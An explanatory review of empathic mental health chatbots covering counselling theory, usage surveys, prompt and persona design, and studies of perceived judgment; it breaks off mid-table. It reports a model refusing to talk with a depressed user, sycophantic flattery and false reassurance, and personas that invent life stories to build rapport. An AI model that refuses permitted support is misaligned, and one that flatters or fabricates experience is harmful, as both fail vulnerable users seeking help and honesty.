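# Empathic Conversational Agents for Mental Health Support: Design, User Trust and the Risk of False Reassurance

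## What is an empathic mental health agent, and what is it supposed to provide?

A conversational agent ("agent" for short) is software that converses with a person in text or speech. An empathic mental health agent is one that people use for counselling or emotional support and that responds warmly, with acceptance and without judgment. Some agents, such as the therapy app Woebot, serve only this purpose, but most people who seek this kind of support from software now use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

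Designers give agents an empathic manner in the hope that people who feel accepted will say more, trust the agent, come back and feel better as a result. Any of these steps can fail. For example, people may not feel accepted by software, or may feel accepted but get no better. An empathic manner may also do harm if warmth leads the agent to tell users what they want to hear, or if users come to rely on it more than they should.

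### What Rogers meant by acceptance

The empathic manner of these agents comes from counselling, and largely from the American psychologist Carl Rogers. In the 1940s he developed client-centred therapy, in which the therapist tries to create conditions for clients to work things out for themselves instead of directing them. Rogers later named three attitudes that the therapist has to bring, which *Revisiting the Organismic Valuing Process Theory of Personal Growth* explains. Empathic understanding means seeing the world from the client's point of view and reflecting it back, so that the client feels heard. Unconditional positive regard means valuing the client as a whole person, whatever the client says or feels. Genuineness, or congruence, means that what the therapist shows matches what the therapist actually experiences.

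In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) argued that acceptance helps clients do the work of therapy themselves by making them less defensive. People who expect judgment protect themselves. If clients feel understood rather than evaluated by the counsellor, they lower their guard and say something deeper, and over time they reach feelings they had denied even to themselves. Once they have seen those feelings clearly, they choose new goals on their own initiative.

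Rogers wrote that the counsellor's acceptance "involves neither approval nor disapproval". The counsellor limits behaviour but not feelings, so a child in play therapy is free to feel like breaking a window but not to break one. Rogers also wanted counsellors to refrain from "questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion, reassurance", which includes much of what a kind friend would do. A counsellor who followed this list would not tell a frightened client that everything will be fine. A designer who cites Rogers in support of an agent that soothes people therefore keeps the warmth of his approach but omits its restraint.

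Rogers claimed that this process was predictable in the great majority of cases. Later research supports a weaker claim. *Speaking the Self*, an article on psychotherapy with refugees, cites a correlation of about 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and how well clients do, and about 0.23 for genuineness. The first figure means that empathy accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in outcomes. Part of that may be because clients who are already improving probably find their therapists more understanding.

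Genuineness is the difficult condition for software to meet. Rogers quoted a young minister learning the method who found that even correct technique came out with "a certain woodenness of response" until there was real warmth behind it. A program can produce the right sentences, but nobody has shown that it has an attitude for them to express. If clients benefit from the impression of being understood, an agent might provide that benefit without feeling anything. Researchers therefore measure perceived empathy, which is how far a user feels understood and cared for, whether or not the agent feels anything.

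### Four replies to one message

In everyday talk, "being supportive" can mean several different things. Suppose a user types, "My friend hasn't answered me for three days. She must hate me." An agent could respond in at least four ways.

| Act | Possible reply | What has to be true for the reply to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | "Three days of silence from a friend hurts. I can see why you're upset." | The feeling is understandable in the circumstances. |
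| Agreement | "You're right. Someone who cared would have written back by now." | The friend really has turned against the user. |
| Reassurance | "I'm sure she doesn't hate you. She's probably just busy." | The friend has not turned against the user. |
| Advice | "Send one short message asking if she's all right, then leave it for a few days." | Doing this would serve the user well. |

Agreement and reassurance both require knowing what the friend thinks, which the agent cannot tell from the user's one message. Reassurance is false when the facts, what the agent knows, or what the agent is do not support it. "I'm sure she doesn't hate you" is therefore false reassurance even if the friend was just busy, because the agent had no basis for certainty. It would be defensible to say that friends often go quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with the other person.

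Validation is the safest of the four because it requires much less evidence, but it can easily shift from acknowledging a feeling to seeming to endorse a belief. "It makes sense that you're hurt" only acknowledges a feeling, whereas an upset reader could well take "It makes sense that you think she hates you" as agreement. In a single sentence, validation can look very much like sycophancy, the term researchers use for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

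Rogers excluded advice, but other schools of therapy do not. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to check thoughts such as "she must hate me" against the evidence, and gives them exercises. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies of agents for young people in clinical care, six of which involved CBT or parts of it. So a typical therapy agent combines an accepting manner borrowed from Rogers with a method that questions what the user believes. Its designers have to decide when it should move from accepting what the user says to questioning it.

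### From ELIZA to language models

The first well-known program of this kind was ELIZA, which imitated a Rogerian therapist. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of it in 1966. ELIZA looked for keywords in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence by fixed rules, so "I am unhappy" might come back as a question about how long the person had been unhappy. When it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase, such as an invitation to go on. The role suited this method because a therapist who only reflects and never advises can keep a conversation going, at least for a while, with no knowledge of the world.

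Weizenbaum did not intend his program as therapy. The Mental Elf's *Conversational agents for mental health apps* recounts that he wanted to show how superficial communication between people and machines is, and that this backfired when some users attributed human-like feelings to the program.

Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). It was a rule-based agent, meaning that it followed a decision tree to choose replies written in advance. Hawke and colleagues describe predefined responses, with software interpreting the user's own words only at certain points in the tree. Any empathy a user found in a reply came from a writer, who had composed it for everyone who reached that branch. The app Wysa began with much the same design. Somebody has read every sentence in such a system before a user sees it, but users bring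 up things the writers did not foresee.

Researchers working with Koko, an online peer-support network, tried a system that reused replies written by people. According to The Mental Elf, the system searched 72,785 earlier posts for one similar to each new post, then returned a well-rated reply to the earlier post. Users rated 79% of these reused replies as good or OK, though they preferred new replies from peers. The replies sometimes got the user's gender wrong, which is hard to avoid when reusing replies written for other people.

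A language model, trained on large amounts of text, generates a new reply each time. Because the reply is new, it can address details of a user's situation that no decision tree could, but nobody has checked it before the user reads it.

Woebot Health retired its Woebot app on 30 June 2025, four years after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the company's programme for postpartum depression a "breakthrough device" designation, which is meant to speed up review. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the app closed because of the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements. She complained more broadly, in STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it. The closure is therefore poor evidence on whether the app helped people.

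Another founder, Joe Braidwood, had a different reason for closing. He launched the therapy platform Yara AI in 2024 and shut it down the following year because he had decided it was too dangerous, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025). General-purpose chatbots stayed available. Their makers do not sell them as treatments, so they have not had to seek the kind of authorisation that Woebot Health was pursuing.

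### Who uses agents for support

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults who were about to start a four-week trial of warmer and colder agents. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% using it weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose AI and only 5% had used a product made for companionship.

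*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a similar number for a different group, from a newer British survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% turned to them for personal and emotional support, 12% very often and 19% occasionally. The odds of doing so fell by about a quarter with each extra decade of age and were about a third lower for men. Education made no significant difference, although it did for practical tasks.

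These figures probably overstate use in the general population. Enock and Margetts recruited through an online research panel, and 93% of their respondents had tried a chatbot. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC which found that 58% of the UK public had tried one and 35% used one weekly. If 31% of those weekly users seek emotional support, the share of all adults is about 11%. This rough estimate is close to the US figure. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share seeking emotional support at 20% of adults under 30 and 2% of those aged 65 and over.

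Some studies report much higher figures, usually because the researchers asked a narrower group or a broader question. In a study described by Gawel (2026) in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates for AI users ranged from 3% to 70%. A fair estimate is that around one in ten adults in the United States, and perhaps in Britain, uses an agent for support, and that the share is closer to one in three among regular chatbot users.

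Young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice is growing. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier in a survey with slightly different wording. About 43% of these users did so at least monthly, and 63% had told nobody. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot, so the users were not only people without access to care.

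People give fairly consistent reasons for using these agents. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions in which users valued agents for being always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and because using them did not risk burdening another person. The British mental health charity Mind (2026) commissioned a survey that included people who had used a chatbot instead of formal support such as a GP or counselling. Of these people, 31% said they preferred the chatbot, and 18% could not get formal support at all.

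The public is less positive about chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, while 17% think they do more to help and a third are unsure. Adults under 30, the age group that uses chatbots most for support, were no more optimistic, with 41% saying they do more to hurt and 23% saying they do more to help.

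### How studies measure whether people get better

In a survey by McBain and colleagues, 92% of young users called the chatbot's advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect flattery rather than good advice. Trials therefore usually measure symptoms, often with two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression over the past two weeks, including low mood, sleep and thoughts of self-harm. Respondents score each from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions and a total of 0 to 21. Higher scores are worse on both, and clinicians commonly treat 10 as the point where symptoms become at least moderate, though neither questionnaire amounts to a diagnosis.

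To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose people who used an agent finish a trial with an average PHQ-9 score of 10, people on a waiting list finish with 12, and the standard deviation is 5. The effect size is 2 divided by 5, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Trials need a comparison group because people tend to join when they feel bad, and many would have improved anyway. An effect size also doesn't show how severe people's symptoms are at the end of the trial. In this example, the average user of the agent has milder symptoms than the average person on the waiting list, but still has moderate symptoms of depression.

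## How is an accepting, non-judgmental manner built into an agent?

Designers can shape an agent's text and what surrounds it on the screen, such as a name, a job title or a moving face, but they cannot give software the attitude that Rogers asked of therapists. Some of these design choices take one sentence of instructions and others take months of work, and researchers have rarely tested them one at a time. *Empathic Conversational Agent Platform Designs and Their Evaluation* (Sanjeewa, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of empathic mental health agents from 2010 to 2023. People evaluated the agent in 16 of the studies, but were asked specifically about its empathy in only five.

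### What an empathic reply consists of

In 2020 Ashish Sharma and colleagues published a scheme for scoring written empathy, developed on posts from online peer-support forums. Raters score each of its three components 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. Applied to the user whose friend has not answered for three days, the scheme might look like this.

| Component | What the writer does | Weak | Strong |
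|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine." | "I'm so sad that you're going through this." |
| Interpretation | Shows an understanding of what the person feels | "I understand how you feel." | "It sounds as if you're frightened of losing her." |
| Exploration | Asks about what the person has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you afraid she's angry about something in particular?" |

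Sharma and colleagues' scheme measures how much empathy a reply expresses, not whether the reply is true, so false reassurance earns a point. Their own example of a weak emotional reaction is "Everything will be fine." The scheme also rates a reply as strong interpretation when the writer describes a similar experience of their own. A forum user may well have had such an experience, but an agent would have to make one up.

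An agent can honestly put a user's meaning into words or ask a good question, because neither requires feelings. "I'm so sad" is harder to justify, because it literally reports the agent's inner state. A designer who wants to meet Rogers's condition of genuineness can rely mostly on interpretation and exploration, and can have the agent write "That sounds painful" instead of "That makes me sad".

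In reflective listening, a counsellor interprets what the client has said and responds with a statement instead of a question. It is a core skill of motivational interviewing, a method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are ambivalent about a change such as drinking less. Suppose a user writes, "I know I should cut down, but a drink is the only thing that gets me to sleep." A simple reflection stays close to what the user said, as in "A drink is how you get to sleep." A complex reflection guesses at what the user left out, as in "You're worried about the drinking, and you're also worried about the nights without it." If the guess is wrong, the user can correct it, and the correction is useful too.

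The simple reflection above repeats only the case for drinking. Motivational interviewers deliberately draw out the client's own reasons for change, because they expect people to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say. An agent instructed only to reflect is not directed to do this, and could spend an hour restating a user's reasons for staying the same.

In *Words are not enough*, Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues (2026) asked ten carers and seven mental health professionals in Britain to try ChatGPT-3.5 for emotional support. Participants complained that it answered in general terms before it had found out enough about them. One professional wanted small acknowledgements such as "I hear you", and one carer wanted the agent to ask afterwards whether it had helped. ChatGPT-3.5 is now an old model, but designers still have to guard against agents answering before they have enough information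 about the user, since people use chatbots mostly to get answers.

### Role, name and persona

A persona is the stable character an agent presents, including its name, tone, stated role and way of responding. With a language model, the designer creates most of the persona by writing a description that the model receives before the conversation starts.

The stated role affects what users expect. Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026), in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, held workshops with 32 Australians aged 18 to 30 to redesign Mia, an agent originally made for clinicians. The participants wanted Mia to be a guide who would help them find services, understand treatments and prepare for appointments, and thought it would be inappropriate for Mia to act as a friend. Some carers in Vafafar and colleagues' study, however,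 thought an agent could be helpful as a kind of friend. The setting may explain the difference, because Mia would be part of a health service, while the carers were trying a general-purpose chatbot on their own problems.

When users can design the character, many make it familiar. In *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (Byrne, 2025), 209 American college students customised a "virtual coach". About 45% made it resemble themselves, and 37% made it resemble someone they knew, such as a sibling or a former therapist. All but three of the women chose a female coach. When students explained their choice of gender, 78% mentioned trust or comfort in talking about their mental health.

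*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generated personas resembling each user in background and troubles. The system first held a short conversation to find out what was worrying the user. It then wrote five characters who shared that worry but differed in details such as age or profession. Each had a background and a story of how they had got through a similar difficulty. The user picked one, and GPT-4o played that character for the rest of the conversation.

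The researchers recruited 210 Americans to talk about careers and employment, and analysed data from 170 after excluding people who failed an attention check or strayed off the topic. One group talked to the matched persona, another to an agent with no persona, and a third to an agent that made brief, generic remarks about itself that were not tailored to the user. For example, it told someone discussing medical school that it admired cardiology. On a scale from 1 to 7, users rated the matched persona's relevance to them at 5.8 on average, compared with 4.2 for each of the other agents. Average ratings for feeling a bond with the agent were 4.3 with the matched persona, 3.3 with the generic remarks and 2.9 with no persona, so the matched persona clearly strengthened the sense of a bond, but only to about the middle of the scale.

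Users also opened up more after the matched agent made a deep personal disclosure, replying with one of their own 62% of the time, compared with 25% after its other messages. Designers of counselling agents would hope for this effect, but the agent's disclosures were fictional. One agent told a user how it had won a promotion by becoming more visible to senior managers. Oh and colleagues warn that in mental health care, feigned experience could lead people to trust an agent too much or put them off seeking professional help. They also acknowledge that letting users choose their persona may have inflated the ratings. Their results show that invented common ground builds rapport in careers advice, but do not justify using it with someone who is grieving or suicidal.

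### The system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's first message. The software resends it with every request, along with the conversation so far. It does not change the model itself, so the same model can be a brisk coding assistant in one app and a gentle listener in another. A system prompt is the cheapest way for a small developer to create an accepting manner, and it is often the only way available.

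Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, tested a prompt that made GPT-4 a "supportive listener". They instructed it to use simple, empathetic language, avoid pushy questions, not prompt anyone to recall traumatic memories, and respect users' choices without commenting on them, even if they seemed unwise. They randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to an hour's chat with the supportive listener, an hour's chat with plain GPT-4, or a waiting list. The women completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (0 to 42) before the chat and a week later. Scores fell significantly more in the supportive-listener group than in the other two, and these women also rated their agent as more empathic than the women who used plain GPT-4 did.

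*Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), a later paper by the same team on the same trial, reports p-values of 0.048 for anxiety and 0.031 for depression. This means that if the three conditions had been equally effective, differences this large would have arisen by chance about 5% and 3% of the time, respectively. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because each group had only 20 women and there was a single follow-up after a week.

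The paper also prints a reply from each agent to a woman who felt depressed. The supportive listener's reply, more than a hundred words long, expressed sympathy, called reaching out courageous, recommended a professional and offered to keep her company. Plain GPT-4's reply apologised, said it was unable to provide the help she needed, and suggested talking to someone who could. If that reply was typical, the trial shows that the supportive instructions worked better than a polite refusal, but not that a warm agent does more good than a neutral one that is willing to talk. Both replies also directed the woman to professionals she would have struggled to find. Sahab and colleagues report that in 2016 Afghanistan had about one psychiatrist for every 430,000 people.

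The instruction not to comment on unwise choices goes further than Rogers, whose counsellors accepted every feeling but set limits on behaviour. It protects a woman from blame for staying with a violent husband, but an agent that followed it literally would also not comment if she said she was going to confront him that night. The researchers monitored the conversations live, which the maker of a public app could hardly do for every user.

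With these problems in mind, a designer might write the short prompt below for a supportive listener. The left-hand column contains the whole prompt.

| Instruction | Counselling principle | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| You are a supportive listener. You are software, not a person or a therapist. Never claim to have feelings or a life story. | Genuineness | Frequent reminders sound like a brush-off, while a single one is easy to forget. |
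| Begin by saying in one sentence what you think the person means and feels. | Empathic understanding, reflective listening | The model parrots the user, or confidently names a feeling the user does not have. |
| Treat every feeling as understandable. Do not treat every belief as true. | Unconditional positive regard | Over a long conversation, validating feelings slides into agreeing with beliefs. |
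| Do not criticise the person's choices. If a choice could seriously hurt someone, say so plainly and kindly. | Acceptance of feelings, limits on behaviour | The model lectures about small risks, or misses a serious one that the user mentions in passing. |
| Ask no more than one question per reply. Do not press for details of painful events. | Exploration at the client's pace | The model never asks the question that would have revealed danger. |
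| Do not promise that things will turn out well. Say what you cannot know. | Rogers's rule against reassurance | The model withholds reassurance that is well founded, for example that a blush is harmless. |
| Use plain words and keep replies under 60 words. | Leaving the client room to lead | The model cuts important safety information short. |
| If the person may be in danger, ask directly whether they are safe now and give local crisis contacts. This overrides everything above. | Duty of care | A figure of speech sets it off, or the sudden change of tone feels like rejection. |

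A model that followed these instructions might answer the user with the silent friend like this: "Three days is a long silence, and it sounds as if you're frightened of losing her. I can't tell why she hasn't written. Did anything happen between you before she went quiet?" Here the agent interprets the user's feelings, explores what happened and admits what it cannot know. The reply contains no emotional reaction in the strict sense, so a rater using Sharma and colleagues' scheme would score it lower than a reply that added "I'm so sad for you".

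A model does not always follow its instructions. Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, published the full prompt for a chatbot that wrote a short "inner thought" before each reply. They told the model not to address the user directly in these thoughts, but it did so in 11.4% of them. This slip was harmless, but a similar failure rate for the last instruction in the table would be dangerous, so developers usually add a separate program to check for signs of crisis.

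### Fine-tuning on example conversations

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers collect conversations in which the replies have the desired manner, then train the model on them until it produces similar replies without instructions. They can also have people compare pairs of replies and train the model towards the kind those people prefer. The resulting manner tends to stay more consistent over a long conversation than one that depends on a prompt.

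Good training examples are hard to find because therapy transcripts are private and scarce. Forum posts are plentiful, but many contain the hasty reassurance and agreement that a counsellor would avoid, and the model learns those habits along with the warmth. If the people who compare replies during training prefer flattering ones, the model learns to flatter. Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate.

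Most of the experiments described here used language models that had already been fine-tuned, but none isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Companies such as OpenAI fine-tune their models before releasing them, so even a model without a system prompt has a manner that somebody chose. GPT-4's refusal to help the depressed woman very probably came from this training, which made it cautious about mental health. Researchers can also adjust warmth without further training by altering a model's internal activations as it runs, as Kirk and colleagues did in their British trial.

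### Memory and the division of work among models

Language models do not retain earlier conversations on their own. An agent can refer to what a user said last week only if its software has stored a transcript or summary and added it to the text the model receives. Designers can therefore decide what an agent stores and for how long.

An agent that remembers past conversations can make users feel known and spare them from retelling a painful story. Participants in Poulsen and colleagues' workshops found it frustrating and even retraumatising to repeat their history to one service after another. Sahab and colleagues instead switched memory off, partly to protect the privacy of the women using their agent. Complaining about the authorities can be dangerous in the women's country, so a record of such complaints could put a user at risk.

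Some developers divide the work among several models, or several copies of one model with different instructions. One might ask about the user's feelings, another choose an exercise and a third decide when to move on. *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) compared three GPT-4o designs over eight days with 66 Farsi speakers. The most elaborate led users through 12 stages of a self-help therapy called the Self-Attachment Technique, with separate agents for different stages. It also summarised the conversation every three messages for later use, and picked exercises to suit the user's mood. The second put the same instructions and therapy material into one long prompt for a single agent. The third was a plain companion given no information about the therapy.

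| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Several agents with memory | One agent, same instructions | Plain companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Memory of past conversations | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

Only the difference in naturalness was statistically significant (p = 0.0018), and it remains significant after correction for the seven main ratings that the researchers compared. The plain companion had the highest average rating for empathy. That difference may be due to chance, but the trial provides no evidence that a more elaborate system makes people feel better understood.

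The several-agent system may have felt more natural simply because its replies were shorter. They averaged 230 characters, compared with 409 for the single agent and 635 for the plain companion, and the system's users exchanged more messages. Elahimanesh and colleagues point to this quicker back-and-forth as a key factor. If they are right, a designer could get much of the benefit by adding one line to the prompt asking for short replies. The trial cannot isolate the effect of reply length, because the stages, the memory and the choice of exercises also changed. Dividing the work among several agents may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as making sure that users reach the exercises.

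### Voice, animated figures and displayed feelings

Therapists also show attention through their faces, posture and tone of voice. Byrne tested whether similar cues improve an agent, using an app called AirHeart that teaches brief cognitive behavioural therapy. In the study, 209 students used the app every other day for two weeks. For half the students, the virtual coach moved, gestured and changed expression, and for the other half it stood still with a blank face. Half of each group could answer the coach's questions aloud, and the rest could only listen.

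Neither feature affected symptoms. Average depression scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about self-harm, fell from 6.4 to 5.5 across all four groups. No group went without the app, so scores may have fallen anyway. The average student had only mild symptoms at the start, which left little room for one version to do better than another.

Students with an animated coach rated the app much higher for ease of use and satisfaction, with an average of 39.9 compared with 23.4 for those with a still one. They also rated the arrangement of information much higher, although all four groups had the same modules and features. Students who liked the coach seem to have rated everything else higher too, so the ratings probably reflect the app's general appeal more than its usefulness.

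Being able to talk to the coach made no significant difference to the ratings, perhaps because the interaction offered so little. Some students complained that the coach's answers seemed scripted and did not depend on what they had said. Of the 170 who suggested improvements, 102 mentioned a robotic voice or manner. Byrne's trial used synthetic speech that newer systems have surpassed, and we can learn little from it about an agent that can hold a fluent spoken conversation.

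Silence is harder to reproduce in an agent. Therapists use it to give clients time to think, and one carer told Vafafar and colleagues that silence was a sign of authenticity. Another said that when an agent goes silent, "you think that it is a technical error". A text agent could show that it is waiting on purpose, for instance by telling the user to take their time. Tone is also difficult. One carer disliked a professional tone because it felt distant, but therapists are not always soothing, since a client can use constant gentleness to avoid a difficult subject.

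Schmidmaier and colleagues tried using text as a substitute for facial expression. In their study, 188 people discussed a difficult interpersonal situation with a chatbot for about ten minutes. The chatbot generated "inner thoughts" of up to six words, such as "That makes me feel frustrated", for every participant but showed them to only half. Participants who saw the thoughts gave the chatbot a median empathy rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 64.5 among those who did not. The effect size was small, and people who saw the thoughts did not write significantly more.

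In this experiment, showing users a claim about the agent's feelings was enough to make it seem more empathic. The researchers recommend that real products avoid claiming actual emotional states, yet their prompt told the model to write in the first person and gave "I feel..." as an example. Nobody has shown how much of the effect would remain if the displayed thoughts covered only what the agent had understood, such as "They seem torn about calling her".

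### What users and trauma-informed care ask for

The young people in Poulsen and colleagues' workshops wanted the agent to be warm and to use plain language that did not sound clinical. Most wanted short answers by default, with more detail on request. They also wanted to choose between typing and speaking, and between guided and open conversation. Much of what they asked for had little to do with tone, so a gentle manner alone would not provide it. They wanted to see how the agent had interpreted their words, what evidence supported its suggestions and where their data went.

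They wanted their conversations to stay private, but they also wanted clinicians to step in if someone was at risk. Their solution was to keep the raw conversation under the user's control and share only the agent's summaries and risk warnings with the service. This is a sensible compromise, although a good summary may reveal what a user wanted to keep private.

Many people who seek mental health support have lived through violence, abuse or other trauma, and careless questions can make them relive it. Trauma-informed care is a framework for avoiding this. The version from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration has six principles, which a designer might apply to an agent as follows.

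| Principle | What it could require of an agent |
|---|---|
| Safety | Never push for details of a traumatic event, and respond properly to danger. |
| Trustworthiness and transparency | Make clear that it is software, what it can do and who can read the conversation. |
| Collaboration and mutuality | Agree with the user on what to work on. |
| Empowerment, voice and choice | Let the user skip a question, change the subject, stop or delete the record. |
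| Peer support | Help the user find people who have been through something similar. |
| Cultural, historical and gender issues | Take account of how the user's background affects what is safe or acceptable to say. |

In *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens*, Kollig, Voelker and colleagues (2026) looked for the principles of trauma-informed care in 38 publications about 28 agents. None mentioned using the framework to guide design or evaluation. All 38 contained language that fitted at least one principle, but this means little because the review only included publications that did. Safety, transparency, collaboration and choice were fairly well covered, while peer support and cultural issues were largely missing.

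These two are also the hardest to provide through an accepting manner. One carer in Vafafar and colleagues' study wanted support from someone in the Black community, who would understand him better. A designer can give an agent knowledge of a community's customs but cannot make it a member. Research on peer support inspired the matched personas that Oh and colleagues built, but peer support works partly because the other person has been through the same thing. An agent can honestly offer this kind of support only by helping the user find such a person.

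## Do people feel less judged by a machine?

Designers of accepting agents often assume that users have less to fear from software than from a person, because a program has no opinion of anyone. Many users agree. *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* reports that people who tried Socrates 2.0, an agent that helps users question their own thoughts, mostly attributed their sense of safety to the absence of judgment. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), 11 interviewees with mental health disorders valued language models as a non-judgmental outlet. But these people had all agreed to use an agent, and anyone who finds machines judgmental probably would not have.

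### The same words, rated as more judgmental

Ryan Raimi, Sezgin Ayabakan and colleagues tested the assumption with a wider group of people in a 2025 *MIS Quarterly* study. They ran four experiments with between 290 and 1,105 participants each, according to Temple University, where Ayabakan works. Participants saw a conversation between a patient and a mental health agent. The researchers told some that the agent was an AI and others that it was a human professional, and kept everything else the same.

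In all four experiments, participants rated the chatbot as more judgmental than the human, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Those who saw it that way were also less willing to use the service, disclose information to it or follow its recommendations. It is less certain that perceived judgment caused this reluctance than that the chatbot label affected the ratings, because the researchers varied only the label, and people who dislike chatbots might well give them low marks on everything.

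The words were identical, so people cannot have been reacting to a harsh reply. The team held 41 in-depth interviews to find out what caused the reaction. Interviewees used "judgmental" to mean that the chatbot rushed to a conclusion without fully grasping the problem. They thought that, without lived experience, it could not understand people deeply enough to make them feel heard. TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* gives the example of a chatbot telling someone that it must be difficult to feel socially isolated, which might be comforting from a therapist but sounds hollow from a chatbot.

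An agent can seem judgmental if it appears to disapprove of the user or to have made up its mind too soon. Suppose a user writes two sentences about a friend who has not answered for three days. The reply "You're being very needy" is disapproving, while "This sounds like anxious attachment, and here are five ways to manage it" is friendly but makes a diagnosis from those two sentences. Unconditional positive regard only addresses disapproval. Avoiding hasty conclusions requires empathic understanding, which Rogers listed separately and which takes more than a gentle tone.

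### What people expect from a stranger and from an AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people across three studies to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and rate what it would be like to share it with an AI chatbot and with a human stranger. On seven-point scales, participants expected the stranger to be more judgmental than the chatbot by 1.32 points (effect size 0.71), but also more supportive by 0.79 points (effect size 0.43).

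These averages combine two groups with very different beliefs. About two-thirds of participants said they would rather talk to the AI, and a third preferred the human.

| Expected difference (effect size) | People who chose the AI | People who chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Human more judgmental (1.17) | No significant difference |
| Emotional support | Human slightly better (0.06) | Human much better (1.40) |
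| Confidentiality | AI better (0.51) | Human better (0.47) |
| Advice | AI better (0.43) | Human better (0.75) |

The assumption behind the non-judgmental persona, that people feel less judged by a machine, therefore holds for people who already prefer an AI. The others saw no difference in judgment and expected the AI to be worse at everything else. The high share of people who chose the AI doesn't show a general preference for it, because the only alternative was a stranger, and few people confide in strangers.

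In the second and third studies, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants a partner, regardless of whom they had chosen. Participants exchanged text messages for five minutes with either a language model (GPT-4o in one study, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) or another participant. The model and the human listener had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic, and participants knew which they were talking to. The analysis covered 944 people who described an experience to their partner.

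Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human, and they felt more empathy from their partner. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI and the human received similar ratings for empathy and enjoyment, but the AI scored half a point higher on satisfaction. Getting the partner they had chosen raised people's ratings of the AI but did not significantly change their ratings of the human.

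A second language model scored the AI's messages for empathy, and the scores did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and those who had not, so the difference in ratings came from how people received the messages. The reason is less clear, because Shi and colleagues could randomise which partner people got but not which one they preferred. People may rate an AI more highly because they got what they asked for, or simply because the people who ask for an AI are the ones who like it.

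After the conversation, participants rated their partner again. Those who had talked to a human found the person 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, while ratings of the AI improved by only 0.52 points. The AI still felt less judgmental, as people had expected, but these changes suggest that the gap shrank by about half, from 1.3 points to roughly 0.6.

Participants had also underestimated the AI's support, which they rated 1.07 points higher than expected, while the human's support was no better than expected. The human listeners were untrained and averaged 15 words a message against the AI's 57, so they were fairly easy for the AI to outperform. Participants also wrote longer messages to the AI (29 words against 21). They may have been opening up more, or just matching the length of the messages they received.

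People were somewhat more likely to choose the kind of partner they had already talked to. When asked whom they would choose next time, 70% of those who had talked to the AI picked an AI, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. In a month-long study by the same team, preferences shifted towards AI in a similar way.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The experiments by Raimi's team and Shi's team differ in at least four ways that could explain their conflicting results. Each explanation leads to a testable prediction.

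| Possible explanation | What it predicts | A study that would test it |
|---|---|---|
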